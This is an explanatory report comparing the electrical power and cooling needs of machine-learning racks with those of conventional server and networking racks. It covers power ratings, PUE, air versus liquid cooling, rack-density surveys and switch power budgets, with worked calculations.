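# Energy and Cooling Demands of Machine-Learning Racks Compared with Conventional Server and Networking Racks

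## How a rack turns electricity into heat, and how air and water carry it away

Data centre operators plan power and cooling by the rack, the standard cabinet that holds servers, network switches and power supplies. Nearly all the electricity a rack uses becomes heat, which the cooling system must carry outdoors for as long as the machines run.

Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked several hundred operators for their most common rack power density, the electrical power that one rack draws. The usual answer was 4 to 5 kilowatts (kW), about as much as two electric kettles, and it has barely changed in more than a decade. Machine-learning racks draw far more, and most of their power goes to accelerators, chips specialised for machine-learning arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). *Integrated Design Principles*, guidance from ASHRAE,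 the American society of heating and cooling engineers, gives a range of about 120 kW to several hundred kW for these racks.

### What a rack holds, and why it gives off heat

A standard rack holds equipment 19 inches (48 cm) wide. Its height is measured in rack units (U) of 1.75 inches (4.4 cm), and a common full-size rack has 42U, or just under 1.9 metres of usable height. An ordinary server fills one or two units. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes accelerated servers, called nodes, at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US government laboratory. One node there has two general-purpose processors (CPUs), four Nvidia H100 GPUs, memory and storage. The node sits in a metal chassis, and a 42U rack typically holds 8 to 12 chassis, with some space left for power and cooling equipment.

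Essentially all the electricity a rack uses becomes heat, because the equipment stores almost no energy and does no mechanical work on the outside world. Current heats the transistors and wires it passes through, and the air moved by the fans gives up its energy as heat in the room. Power supplies also lose energy as heat. Van Geet and Sickinger (2024), in *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*, put older server power supplies at 60 to 70 per cent efficiency and the best current ones at up to 92. At 65 per cent, a supply that draws 1,000 W from the mains turns 350 W directly into heat and passes 650 W to the electronics, where it also becomes heat almost immediately.

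A rack needs as many watts of cooling as it draws in power. APC's *Calculating Total Cooling Requirements for Data Centers*, a guide from a maker of power and cooling equipment, lists one exception, routers for internet telephony, which send part of their power through the cable to the phones.

### Rated, provisioned and measured power

If heat equals power, an estimate of a rack's heat depends on getting its power right. Published power figures for the same rack can differ by a third or more, usually because they describe different quantities.

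Rated power is the maximum that the maker says a device or rack can draw. The corresponding figure for a chip is its thermal design power, which now routinely exceeds 1,000 W for machine-learning chips, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026). Provisioned power is what an operator sets aside for the rack when planning the facility, and it is usually less than the rated power. Measured power is what the rack draws under a real workload.

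*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta, 2026) gives three quite different power figures for the company's racks of 36 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, any of which an article could accurately report. With no allowance for partial use, the components in a rack add up to 72.1 kW. Meta's planners scaled each component by how hard it typically works (60 per cent for solid-state drives, for example, and 90 per cent for the chips that link the GPUs), which brought the total to 56.0 kW. Because the parts almost never peak together, the planners then cut the total by roughly another tenth and provisioned 49.2 kW.

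The planners allotted 960 W to each GPU, although the chip can draw 1,200 W, because a larger number of slightly slower chips does more computation with the same supply of electricity. Briefly exceeding the plan does not cause a blackout, because circuit breakers respond to both the size and the duration of an overload. One of Meta's distribution panels may tolerate a 10 per cent overload for 17 minutes, but a 40 per cent overload trips it in 60 seconds.

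In the 1990s and early 2000s, planners typically sized cooling from the nameplate power rating, according to ASHRAE's *Emergence and Expansion of Liquid Cooling in Mainstream Data Centers* (2021). Equipment drew less power than its nameplate rating, which left a comfortable margin of spare cooling. Planners now estimate the real draw more closely, so that margin has been used up.

Measured power depends on what the machine is doing. The processors of an NLR node have a combined rating of 3,520 W, but draw about 420 W when idle, based on Vercellino and colleagues' readings for each chip. When the team trained an image generator on sixteen nodes, processor power swung between roughly 12 and 48 kW, against a combined rating of 56 kW. In ordinary business computing, power tends to stay well below the rating because servers are lightly used. Van Geet and Sickinger put average server utilisation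 there at 20 to 40 per cent.

A rack's measured power also depends on where the meter sits. *Green500* (2026), which describes qualifying a cluster named Kuma for a ranking of energy-efficient supercomputers, first used readings from the power distribution units, the strips inside each rack that feed the equipment. These units sampled power 4,000 times a second and reported it once a second. Their total covered all ten racks, including one that held only administration machines and shared storage. The team also metered the supply rails above the racks. Meta's engineers used sensors inside the racks' power supplies, which are present throughout the fleet, and found that they read consistently higher than an oscilloscope on the rack's input. The engineers therefore took the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum, and the result closely matched the more accurate sensors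 on the distribution panels.

For cooling, rated power is a safe upper limit, but measured power is a better guide to the heat a rack actually produces. Provisioned power is the figure to use for working out how many racks fit in a building.

### Power usage effectiveness

The racks are only part of a facility's electricity bill. Chillers, pumps, fans, lights and losses in the electrical gear take the rest. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the standard measure of that overhead:

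PUE = total power of the facility ÷ power of its computing equipment

A facility whose computing equipment draws 1,000 kW, and which draws 1,520 kW altogether, has a PUE of 1.52.

That is also the 2026 average that Donnellan and colleagues calculated from 644 operators' answers. The Green Grid, an industry consortium, introduced the measure in 2007. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives a 2025 average of 1.09 across the company's data centres. ASHRAE considers values near 1.10 achievable in buildings designed around liquid cooling, compared with about 1.4 to 1.6 in traditional ones.

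Donnellan and colleagues recommend PUE mainly for following one site over time, because it ignores water consumption and the efficiency of the computers themselves and is strongly affected by climate. It can also mislead when comparing air cooling with liquid cooling, because the fans inside a server count as computing equipment. ASHRAE found in 2021 that fans take 10 to 20 per cent of the power in some of the denser air-cooled servers, which is at least 5 kW in a 50 kW rack. If the building spends another 15 kW supporting that rack, the PUE is 65 ÷ 50, or 1.30. If liquid cooling then replaces the fans and the 15 kW stays the same, the total drops to 60 kW and the computing equipment to 45 kW. The PUE worsens to 1.33, although the building uses less electricity.

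### One kilowatt in air and in water

The physics of carrying heat away in a moving fluid fits in one line, which engineers use for air and water alike:

heat per second = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Mass flow is how many kilograms of fluid pass each second. Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of the fluid by one degree. The temperature rise is how much warmer the fluid is when it leaves than when it enters.

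Removing 1 kW of heat, or 1,000 joules per second, takes about 75 litres of air per second if the air warms by 11 °C on its way through the server. Air has a specific heat of about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree, so the flow must be 1,000 ÷ (1,005 × 11), or 0.090 kg per second. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kg, so this is 0.075 cubic metres per second. Upsite's *IT Equipment Delta T and Flow Rate* gives the industry's rule of thumb, which multiplies the watts by 3.16 and divides by the rise in degrees Fahrenheit to get cubic feet per minute. For 1 kW and a 20 °F rise, the result is 158 cubic feet per minute, which is the same flow.

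Water has a specific heat of about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius. If the water warms by 10 °C, removing 1 kW of heat takes 1,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10), or 0.024 kg of water per second, which is about 1.4 litres per minute. Doing the same with air takes 4,500 litres per minute.

Water holds more heat than air per unit of volume mainly because it is denser. Stream Data Centers, a US developer, says water is more than 800 times denser than air and has about four times the specific heat. Multiplying these gives 3,200, the factor that the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell also uses for heat capacity per unit of volume. The constants in the worked example give a ratio closer to 3,500 for equal temperature rises. NLR's *High-Performance Computing Data Center Warm-Water Liquid Cooling* gives a looser figure of about 1,000 times the cooling capacity, but even that would not change the practical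 conclusion.

Air needs much more space than water to carry away the same heat. Both flows grow in proportion to power, so a 10 kW rack needs 0.75 cubic metres of air per second and a 100 kW rack needs 7.5. Cooling the same 100 kW with water takes about 143 litres per minute, which at two metres per second fits through a pipe 4 cm across. Air has to pass between circuit boards and memory modules, which is a large part of why air cooling reaches a limit in racks of eight-GPU servers.

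Operators can reduce the flow of air or water by letting it warm up more. Upsite compares two ways of installing 5 kW of servers. Ten 500 W machines with a 20 °F (11 °C) rise draw 790 cubic feet of air per minute, while a chassis of sixteen thin "blade" servers with a 35 °F (19 °C) rise draws 451. 7x24 Exchange, an association of data-centre operators, gives 20 to 35 °F as the normal range for computing equipment. Going much beyond that range is hard because the air leaving the processors passes over power supplies and optical connectors at the back of the rack, which have their own temperature limits. ASHRAE notes that fans often have to speed up to protect these parts even when the processor is cool enough.

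### From the chip to the outdoors

Cooling a chip takes a temperature difference as well as flow, because heat moves only from warmer things to cooler ones. Each step on the way outdoors uses part of the difference between the chip's temperature and the outdoor temperature. The temperature difference is most limited at the first step, from chip to fluid. Engineers describe this step by its thermal resistance, which is the temperature difference between the chip's case and the fluid divided by the chip's power. If the case can run 40 °C hotter than the fluid, a 250 W chip needs a resistance of at most 0.16 °C per watt, and a 1,000 W chip needs at most 0.04.

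In an air-cooled server, fans blow air across a finned metal heat sink on the chip. Operators arrange racks in rows so that the fronts face a cold aisle and the backs face a hot aisle. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* describes a layout in which cool air rises from a space under the floor and warm air from the hot aisle returns to the cooling equipment. This equipment is typically a computer room air handler, a large fan unit in which cold water in a coil absorbs the heat. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Liquid Cooling* explains that the distance to the cooling equipment is a weakness because a lot of air has to cross the room. Operators shorten the trip with in-row coolers, which stand between the racks, or with a rear-door heat exchanger, which resembles a car radiator and hangs on the back of the rack.

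The building's water loop then carries the heat. Many facilities send that water through a chiller, a refrigeration machine that cools it below the outdoor temperature. The chiller passes the heat to a cooling tower, which sheds it largely by evaporating water. This process uses both electricity and water, and refrigeration and evaporation are hard to avoid when the servers need cool air. According to Burns & McDonnell, some operators now accept air at up to 32 °C at the server inlet. Even they need a chiller or evaporation on a 35 °C afternoon.

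Liquid cooling changes how heat leaves the chip, which in turn changes how it leaves the building. A cold plate, a metal plate with liquid running through it, replaces the heat sink. The warmed liquid flows to a coolant distribution unit, where a heat exchanger transfers its heat to the building's water loop and a pump returns the liquid to the racks. Because the liquid takes up heat right at the chip, it can arrive much warmer than air could. According to ASHRAE, the latest GPUs accept liquid from the building at 45 °C. On most days, outdoor air can cool the loop back to that temperature through a dry cooler, an outdoor radiator with fans that needs no compressor and evaporates no water. Extreme heat still requires some evaporative cooling.

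Few racks do without air cooling. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory describes most liquid-cooled designs as hybrids, and when its researchers fitted cold plates to the processors of conventional servers, the liquid typically removed only 50 to 60 per cent of the heat. At 60 per cent, a 100 kW rack would leave 40 kW for the room's air to remove, several times the total power most racks draw. Newer machine-learning racks cool many more of their components with liquid, so it is useful to know how much of a particular rack's heat is left for the air.

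In orbit there is no outdoor air and no water to evaporate, and the last step can only be infrared radiation from a panel.

### Total heat and concentrated heat

The total heat a data centre must reject equals the power of its computing equipment multiplied by its PUE, because the overhead also turns into heat. With 1,000 kW of computing, a facility at the average PUE of 1.52 rejects 1,520 kW, and one at 1.10 rejects 1,100 kW. Engineers use this total to size the chillers, towers, dry coolers and grid connection. The total does not depend on how the operator divides the computers among racks.

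The other problem is how concentrated the heat is at the rack. A hundred racks of 10 kW and ten racks of 100 kW both give off 1,000 kW in total, and both need 75 cubic metres of air per second if the air warms by 11 °C. With only ten racks, however, ten times as much air has to pass through each cabinet.

A building can therefore have plenty of cooling in total and still be unable to cool a particular rack. Many operators respond by spreading the heat out. ASHRAE observed in 2021 that data centres were gradually putting less equipment in each rack as they replaced old servers with hotter ones, to stay within their existing power and cooling. Meta could not do that with 36 GPUs that had to sit close together, and its building supplied no chilled water to the racks. Ardestani and colleagues describe Meta's solution, air-assisted liquid cooling, in which two extra cabinets beside each compute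 rack take the heat out of the rack's liquid and blow it into the room. The building's air still carries the heat away, but it collects most of it in the extra cabinets instead of in the compute rack.

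## Conventional server racks: about 5 to 15 kilowatts, cooled by air

Most racks are conventional ones, which hold general-purpose servers that run databases, websites and business software. The air in the room takes up their heat directly, so they need nothing like Meta's extra cabinets. A rack's total heat is the sum of the heat from its parts.

### One server, idle and busy

A typical conventional server has two processors, each in its own socket on the main circuit board. Single-socket servers are becoming more common as processors get more cores, but in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) expect two-socket servers to remain the majority of shipments through 2030.

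SPEC's *Dell Inc. PowerEdge R7725 (AMD EPYC 9845)* (2026) records a test that Dell ran in June 2026 on a current two-socket server with 160 cores in each processor. (SPEC is a consortium that maintains standard computer benchmarks.) The server drew 711 W at full load, 459 W at half load, 348 W at 30 per cent and 110 W when idle. Going from idle to a tenth of full load added 125 W, while each further tenth added about 50 W, so at a tenth of full load the server already drew about a third of its maximum power.

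The meter was on the input side of the server's power supply, so the 711 W includes the power that the supply loses as heat. At the 92 per cent efficiency that Van Geet and Sickinger give for the best supplies, the loss is about 57 W.

Configuration matters a great deal. Another version of the same Dell model, in SPEC's *Dell Inc. PowerEdge R7725* (2026), drew 879 W at full load and 811 W at 70 per cent, while doing less than half as much work. Among other recent two-socket servers, two Intel-based machines drew 647 and 753 W at full load (SPEC, 2025), and an AMD-based one listed a quarter earlier drew 800 W (SPEC, 2025).

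Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, however, found that servers in SPEC's database had about 150 cores per processor, against about 50 in the servers that data centres typically buy. The report favours data from the Green Grid, in which two-socket servers had an average maximum power of 600 W in 2023, and projects 782 W for 2028. Interpolating linearly between those figures gives about 709 W for 2026, almost exactly what Dell's machine drew.

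Dell's idle figure is a poorer guide to ordinary servers. The tested machine idled at 15 per cent of its maximum, but it had one small drive, one connected network port and an operating system set to save power. Smith and colleagues assume that conventional servers idle at 30 per cent or more. Some servers idle at more than half their maximum. *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) reports an Intel-based server that idled at 251 W against a maximum of 460 W, and an AMD-based one that idled at 204 W against 310 W. Almost half of the AMD server's idle power went to two add-in network cards.

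### From one server to a full rack

New racks tend to hold 16, 24 or 32 servers, according to Donnellan and colleagues, because those numbers make good use of the ports on a network switch. To get from there to a rack's typical power, one also has to know how busy the servers are. Smith and colleagues use a simple formula:

average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

Utilisation is the share of its maximum computing work that a server does, averaged over the year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects it to reach about 20 per cent in companies' own data centres by the late 2020s, 35 per cent in colocation centres, where companies rent space for their machines, and 50 per cent at the largest cloud operators. A server with a maximum of 709 W and an idle draw of 213 W (30 per cent) therefore averages 213 + 0.2 × 496, or 312 W, in a company data centre. Multiplying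 by the number of servers gives these rack totals, in kilowatts:

| Servers in the rack | All idle | 20% utilised | 35% utilised | 50% utilised | All at full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| 24 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 22.7 |

In the formula, power rises in a straight line with load, which does not fit Dell's measurements at low load. The error is small because the higher idle figure offsets it. The formula gives 312 W at 20 per cent load, where Dell measured 291 W, and 461 W at half load, where Dell measured 459 W.

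Conventional racks normally draw 5 to 15 kW. Sixteen lightly used servers draw 5 kW. Two-socket servers shipped before 2014 drew at most about 365 W each, so sixteen of them would have drawn no more than about 5.8 kW.

Storage adds less to a rack's power draw than one might expect. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory puts a modern flash drive at 11 W and a hard disk at 6.4 W. Four flash drives in each of sixteen servers add 0.7 kW, and the disks in a 600-disk rack draw only 3.8 kW. A hard disk draws power whenever it spins, while a flash drive does so mainly when reading or writing.

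The largest conventional servers have many processors, and companies buy them for very large databases and scientific work. The laboratory assumes that a four-socket machine draws twice as much power as a two-socket one, and that a machine with 16 or more processors draws 10 kW, as much as a whole rack of smaller servers.

### Why the rating overstates the load

Dell's test server had a 1,500 W power supply. A planner who relied on that rating would set aside 24 kW for a rack of sixteen servers. Such a rack draws 11.3 kW with every server at full load and averages 5 kW in a company data centre, about a fifth of the power supplies' combined rating.

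According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, servers "rarely, if ever" draw their full rated power. Part of the gap arises because makers calculate the rating by adding up the highest possible draw of every component, as if all of them peaked at once. They have to be this cautious because the rating determines the size of the power supply and the wiring. The rest of the gap comes from low utilisation, because companies buy enough servers for their busiest hour and some spares in case others fail.

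The full-load figure is the useful one for planning. Electrical and cooling capacity sized to it can handle the rare hour when everything is busy, and the operator doesn't pay for capacity that the rack can never use.

### What operators report

Real data centres match this arithmetic fairly well. Donnellan and his co-authors work for the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and advises data centres, and they ran their survey online in the spring of 2026. For the question about the most common rack density, 679 owners and operators chose from a set of bands:

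| Most common rack density | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| 1–3 kW | 14% |
| 4–5 kW | 28% |
| 6–7 kW | 16% |
| 8–9 kW | 11% |
| 10–14 kW | 14% |
| 15–19 kW | 6% |
| 20–29 kW | 5% |
| 30–39 kW | 2% |
| 40–49 kW | 1% |
| 50 kW or more | 3% |

At 69 per cent of sites, the most common rack density is below 10 kW. The median site falls in the 6–7 kW band.

The average of all the answers is higher. It passed 11 kW for the first time in 2026, up from 9 kW the year before, and a few very dense sites account for most of the increase. Donnellan and colleagues found that without the sites where a typical rack exceeds 30 kW, the average was 7.8 kW, against 7.5 kW in 2025. If each site is counted at the middle of its band in the table, those below 50 kW contribute about 8.6 kW to the overall average. The top 3 per cent of sites must contribute the remaining 2.5 kW or so, which means that their typical racks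 draw roughly 80 kW each.

The survey also covered the densest rack at each site. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), which summarizes the results, shows that the densest rack draws less than 10 kW at a quarter of sites, 10 to 19 kW at 36 per cent, 20 to 49 kW at 26 per cent, and 50 kW or more at 13 per cent, up from 10 per cent in 2025. Many operators therefore have a handful of dense racks in an otherwise ordinary room.

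Business software is a more common reason for those dense racks than machine learning. When Donnellan and colleagues asked which applications drove the highest densities, allowing several answers, 59 per cent of respondents chose business software such as databases and accounting systems, and 27 per cent chose high-performance computing for engineering and science. Training generative AI models, running them, and mainframe work each got 21 per cent. Above 50 kW, scientific computing and AI training lead.

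The authors expect new racks of ordinary servers to settle at around 10 kW, which is what 32 servers draw at 20 per cent utilisation in the first table. Whether this becomes the norm depends largely on how heavily operators use their servers.

### Why AFCOM's average is 27 kW

AFCOM, an association of data-centre professionals, reports a much higher figure. *The Data Center Density Dilemma* (Kleyman, 2026) gives an average rack density of 27 kW from the association's latest survey, up from 16 kW a year earlier and 6.1 kW in the survey's first edition.

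Uptime asked for the most common rack density at a site. *2024 State of the Data Center Report* (Kleyman, 2024) describes AFCOM's figure as the "estimated mean rack density" in respondents' primary data centres. If a site has 90 racks at 5 kW and 10 machine-learning racks at 130 kW, its most common density is 5 kW but its mean is 17.5 kW. If 18 of the 100 racks are machine-learning racks, the mean rises to 27.5 kW and the most common density is still 5 kW. AFCOM then averages these means across respondents, so a few very dense sites can raise the result further.

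The two groups of respondents also differ, though it is hard to tell by how much. Uptime's 801 owners and operators come from every region, and 53 per cent of them run data centres for their own companies. AFCOM recruited more loosely. Kleyman (2025), in *From The Desk of Bill Kleyman*, invited readers to take the survey through an open link, with gift cards for the first 100 people and a deadline of 14 November 2025. AFCOM's sites may also be larger. A Business Wire release on the 2025 edition gives a mean facility size of 32 megawatts, whereas 40 per cent of Uptime's respondents work at sites with less than 3 megawatts of computing capacity. This comparison is only a hint, since a few very large campuses can raise the mean considerably.

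Timing does not explain the gap, because AFCOM's answers came first, about five months before Uptime's.

Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density* (2026) treats AFCOM's 27 kW figure as a check on industry hype, on the grounds that AFCOM's members run traditional data centres. That reading is hard to reconcile with Uptime's results, in which only about one site in nine has a typical rack at 20 kW or above. The AFCOM figure is more plausibly a sign that many ordinary operators have installed some very dense racks. Its rise from 16 to 27 kW in one year probably reflects a real trend, but the size of the jump may also depend partly on who answered the survey.

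Uptime's modal densities are the better guide for designing a room for conventional servers, and its figures for the highest-density rack show how often a site needs more than room air to cool part of its floor. Neither survey establishes how much power the world's racks draw in total, since a site with fifty racks counts as much as one with five thousand. Both also rely on respondents' estimates, which may mix measured and provisioned power.

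### Cooling an 8 kW rack with room air

An 8 kW rack is close to Uptime's average excluding the densest sites. Each kilowatt needs 75 litres of air per second when the air warms by 11 °C, so the rack needs 0.6 cubic metres per second, or about 1,260 cubic feet per minute. If the air can warm by 19 °C, the rack needs 0.35 cubic metres per second.

The front of a full-size rack has about 0.9 square metres of opening for equipment, so the air enters at an average of 0.7 metres per second, slower than walking pace. Getting that much air to the rack is harder. In a room with a raised floor, the air typically rises through perforated tiles about 60 cm square. If one tile supplies the whole rack and a quarter of its surface is open, the air must pass through the holes at nearly 7 metres per second.

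ASHRAE recommends an air temperature of 18 to 27 °C at the server inlet, and Dell's test ran near the middle of that range, at 22.6 °C. With an 11 °C rise, that air leaves the back of the rack at about 34 °C. Data centers use separate cold and hot aisles to keep this exhaust away from the inlets of other servers.

Hot and cold air always mix somewhat in an open room, because hot air drifts over the tops of the racks, around the ends of the rows and through empty slots. If a fifth of the air entering the servers is exhaust from the hot aisle, the inlet temperature settles 2.75 °C above that of the air the cooling system supplies. To keep the inlet at 27 °C, the operator has to supply air at about 24 °C, which makes the chillers run longer.

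Busy periods make the mixing worse. A rack of 24 servers that averages 7.5 kW can reach 17 kW when every server is at full load, and the fans speed up to move as much as 1.3 cubic metres of air per second. If the cold aisle cannot supply that much, the fans draw the rest from the hot side.

Cheap remedies include blanking panels, which cover the empty slots in a rack, and containment, which closes off an aisle with doors and a roof or curtains. Upsite also mentions badly placed floor tiles and unsealed cable openings, which waste cold air before it reaches a server. Donnellan and colleagues list panels and containment, along with warmer supply air and better controls, among the measures that cut the average PUE from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014. Operators still rely on these measures as racks get denser. According to Kleyman, 58 per cent of the AFCOM respondents who were raising density in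 2024 were doing so mainly by improving airflow, and 42 per cent were using containment.

According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, small and midsize data centres commonly use computer room air conditioners, which pass refrigerant through coils inside the room, because they are simple and inexpensive. Larger sites usually have room air handlers. Either kind can cool a room of 8 kW racks without any liquid reaching the servers.

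Some sites can switch off refrigeration for part of the year by using an airside economiser, a system of dampers and filters that brings in outdoor air directly when the weather is cool enough. Each degree the operator can raise the supply air temperature adds hours when this is possible. Blanking panels in the racks allow warmer supply air, so they can reduce the chiller's running time.

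## Networking racks: switches, optics and their heat

Servers connect to the rest of the data centre through a network switch, which forwards data between the cables plugged into it. In the most common arrangement, described in *Energy-Aware Data Center Management* (2025), a switch sits at the top of each server rack to keep the cabling short. Larger switches connect the racks to one another. Operators usually put these larger switches in networking racks, along with routers, which link the building to outside networks, and patch panels, which are rows of sockets where cables meet.

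The heat of a networking rack comes from its switches and routers and the optical transceivers plugged into them, while its patch panels draw no power. A transceiver is a finger-sized module that turns electrical signals into light for a fibre and back again.

### What one switch draws

Conventional switches draw little power. An IBM manual on ManualsLib gives roughly 150 to 200 W for a 64-port switch with every port busy and the fans at high speed. This switch carries storage traffic, but its parts are much like those of an ordinary top-of-rack switch, so the figure is a reasonable guide for both. At 200 W, one such switch adds about 2.5 per cent to the heat of an 8 kW server rack.

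The switches in machine-learning clusters move far more data than the IBM model, which handles about 2 terabits per second. A common type today has 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second, or 51.2 terabits per second in total. Cisco's (2026) data sheet for one such switch lists a typical power of 995 W and a maximum of 2,779 W. Dell gives a maximum of 2,848 W for its equivalent.

The maximum reflects unusually demanding conditions. STORDIS's *AIS800 64O AIS800 64D Datasheet R02* (2023) lists those behind a nearly identical figure, 2,775 W: full traffic, a room at 40 °C, fans at full speed and 64 transceivers drawing 18 W each. Cisco's typical figure of 995 W is low, since it leaves little power for a full set of transceivers.

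Adding up the parts gives a more useful estimate of a switch's power. Gazettabyte, a news site on optical networking, reports that Broadcom's 51.2-terabit switching chip draws less than 512 W. UfiSpace lists a typical power of 768 W, without transceivers, for a switch built around that chip, so the fans, control computer and power-supply losses account for at least 256 W. Sixty-four transceivers at 18 W add 1,152 W, bringing the total to about 1.9 kW, of which the transceivers use 60 per cent.

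Most of the remaining gap between 1.9 and 2.8 kW is probably fan power. A fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a fan at half speed uses about an eighth of its full-speed power.

Unlike servers, switches draw nearly as much power when idle as when busy. *A Survey on AI-driven Energy Optimisation* (2024) cites a study in which high-capacity routers and switches used 80 to 90 per cent of their maximum power at idle, while Dell's test server used 15 per cent. A networking rack therefore gives off almost the same heat however much traffic it carries.

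### From one switch to a rack

The newest generation doubles the bandwidth again, to 102.4 terabits per second. Nvidia's manual for its Spectrum-6 switches lists a typical power of 3.94 kW for the air-cooled model with its transceivers. For the older 25.6-terabit generation, Nvidia lists 670 W with passive copper cables, which need no transceivers. Sixty-four 400-gigabit optical modules would add about 640 W, based on the 8 to 12 W per module that AscentOptics, a transceiver seller, quotes for standard types.

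A rack with twelve switches makes the generations easy to compare:

| Switch | Power of one, with optics | Rack of twelve | Watts per terabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 2 terabits | 0.2 kW | 2.4 kW | about 100 |
| 25.6 terabits | 1.3 kW | 16 kW | 51 |
| 51.2 terabits | 1.9 kW | 23 kW | 37 |
| 102.4 terabits, air-cooled | 3.9 kW | 47 kW | 38 |

A conventional networking rack is one of the cooler racks in a data center, but a rack of 51.2-terabit switches draws two or three times as much power as most server racks. A planner who used the maximum on the data sheet would set aside 33 kW for that rack instead of 23 kW.

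Until recently, each generation of switches moved data more efficiently than the one before. Air-cooled switches did not become more efficient between the 51.2 and 102.4 terabit-per-second generations. Broadcom's chip has continued to improve, since its 102.4-terabit model draws "well below 1,000 watts", a product manager told Gazettabyte. Transceivers and fans account for most of the rest of the switch's power.

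### Meta's back-end network

Machine-learning clusters use more network power partly because they need a second network. In a conventional data centre, one network carries all traffic. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they must continually exchange intermediate results, and operators build a separate "back-end" network for this. In Meta's GB200 cluster, each GPU has 200 gigabits per second on the ordinary front-end network and 800 on the back-end. Nvidia's reference design provides half as much back-end bandwidth per GPU. Meta's engineers doubled it because they wanted the cluster to work as part of a larger one.

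Ardestani and colleagues, whose paper explains how Meta divided a 150 MW site among 83,000 GPUs and their supporting equipment, budgeted the back-end network for every two racks of 36 GPUs as follows:

| Layer | Power per switch | Switches per two GPU racks | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack switches | 1.88 kW | 3 | 5.6 kW |
| Fabric switches | 1.88 kW | 0.5 | 0.9 kW |
| Spine switches | 1.99 kW | 2.25 | 4.5 kW |
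| Total | | 5.75 | 11.1 kW |

Data from a GPU passes through a rack switch first and continues to the higher layers only if it has farther to go. The fractions arise because many racks share the upper switches, and the total was calculated from unrounded figures.

The figures of 1.88 and 1.99 kW in the paper's "Rack Power" column are averages per switch, according to the accompanying text, not totals for a networking rack. They are close to the 1.9 kW estimated above for a 51.2-terabit switch. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025 The Open Future of Networking Hardware for AI* (2025) describes 51.2-terabit switches with 64 ports as the basis of the company's recent back-end networks.

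The 11.1 kW is 154 W per GPU, or 12.8 MW across 83,000 GPUs, which is consistent with the 8 to 9 per cent of site power that the paper reports. If Meta's transceivers draw 18 W each, those at the switches use about 6.6 of the 11.1 kW to convert signals to light and back.

The network's share of power has grown with newer hardware. Ardestani and colleagues put it at 6 per cent for the same 150 MW filled with H100s, Nvidia's previous GPU. That budget fits 108,000 H100s, against 86,000 GB200s in the plan, so network power per GPU rose faster than the network's share, from roughly 80 W to 140 W.

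### The network inside the accelerator rack

Those figures leave out a large part of the network, which is inside the GPU racks. GPUs that work closely together use a much faster "scale-up" network, which in every Meta rack runs through 18 Nvidia NVSwitch chips rated at 580 W each. The planners counted the chips at 90 per cent of that rating, or 9.4 kW per rack. By that count, two racks need 18.8 kW for NVSwitch chips, compared with 11.1 kW for all the back-end switches that serve them.

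Power Systems Design, in an article on a new Marvell chip, reports that switching and networking components use 15 to 25 per cent of an accelerator rack's power. Marvell benefits from a high estimate because it sells low-power switch chips, but Meta's power budget supports the figure. Meta's planners reached a total of 56.0 kW before their final cut, and the NVSwitches alone account for 17 per cent of it. Subtracting the GPUs, processors, drives, fans and supply losses from that total leaves 14.5 kW, or 26 per cent. Nearly all of that is network equipment, including 162 transceivers and two front-end switches.

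This network stays in the rack partly because copper cables can carry such fast signals only a couple of metres, and within that range they need no transceivers. Delay is another reason. Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues (2026) note in *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* that extending a scale-up network beyond one rack usually requires more layers of switches or longer paths, which slow down models that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

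Meta's own accelerators follow the same pattern. In *OCP Summit 2026*, Sunkad and Baldonado (2026) describe a system in which a 51.2-terabit switch gives each accelerator 6.4 terabits per second. One switch therefore has enough bandwidth for eight accelerators, compared with 64 at the 800 gigabits per second of the GB200 back-end network. Meta's next design puts 72 accelerators in a rack with 102.4-terabit switch chips.

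Scale-up switches sit inside the accelerator rack, so their heat counts toward that rack's cooling load. A networking rack's load consists of the back-end and front-end switches outside the accelerator rack.

### Cooling switches with air

Many older switches draw air in on one side and blow it out on the other, which does not fit the cold-aisle, hot-aisle layout. In *Use of ducting to improve inlet air conditions for side-to-side airflow switches*, Fleming and Narasimhan (2012) describe how this can send hot exhaust into neighbouring equipment or, in a cabinet, back into the switch's own inlet. They used airflow simulations and tests to design ducts that fixed the problem and made the switches compatible with separate hot and cold aisles.

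Current switches blow air from one end to the other, but buyers have to choose the direction. Servers usually have their network sockets at the back, so a top-of-rack switch is easiest to cable with its ports facing the hot aisle. It then needs fans that exhaust on the port side. Cisco's 51.2-terabit switch and Nvidia's air-cooled 102.4-terabit switch take air in on the port side. With its ports facing the hot aisle, either would draw in the servers' exhaust, which was about 34 °C in the 8 kW rack example, close to Nvidia's limit of 35 °C for incoming air.

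The advantage of port-side intake is that the coolest air reaches the transceivers first. Commercial modules have a case temperature limit of about 70 °C, well below what the switching chip can tolerate. With air at 35 °C, an 18 W module needs a thermal resistance of at most 1.9 °C per watt. A 30 W module, the most the STORDIS switch supports in any port, needs at most 1.2 °C per watt. In a rack that holds only switches, the operator can turn every port toward the cold aisle.

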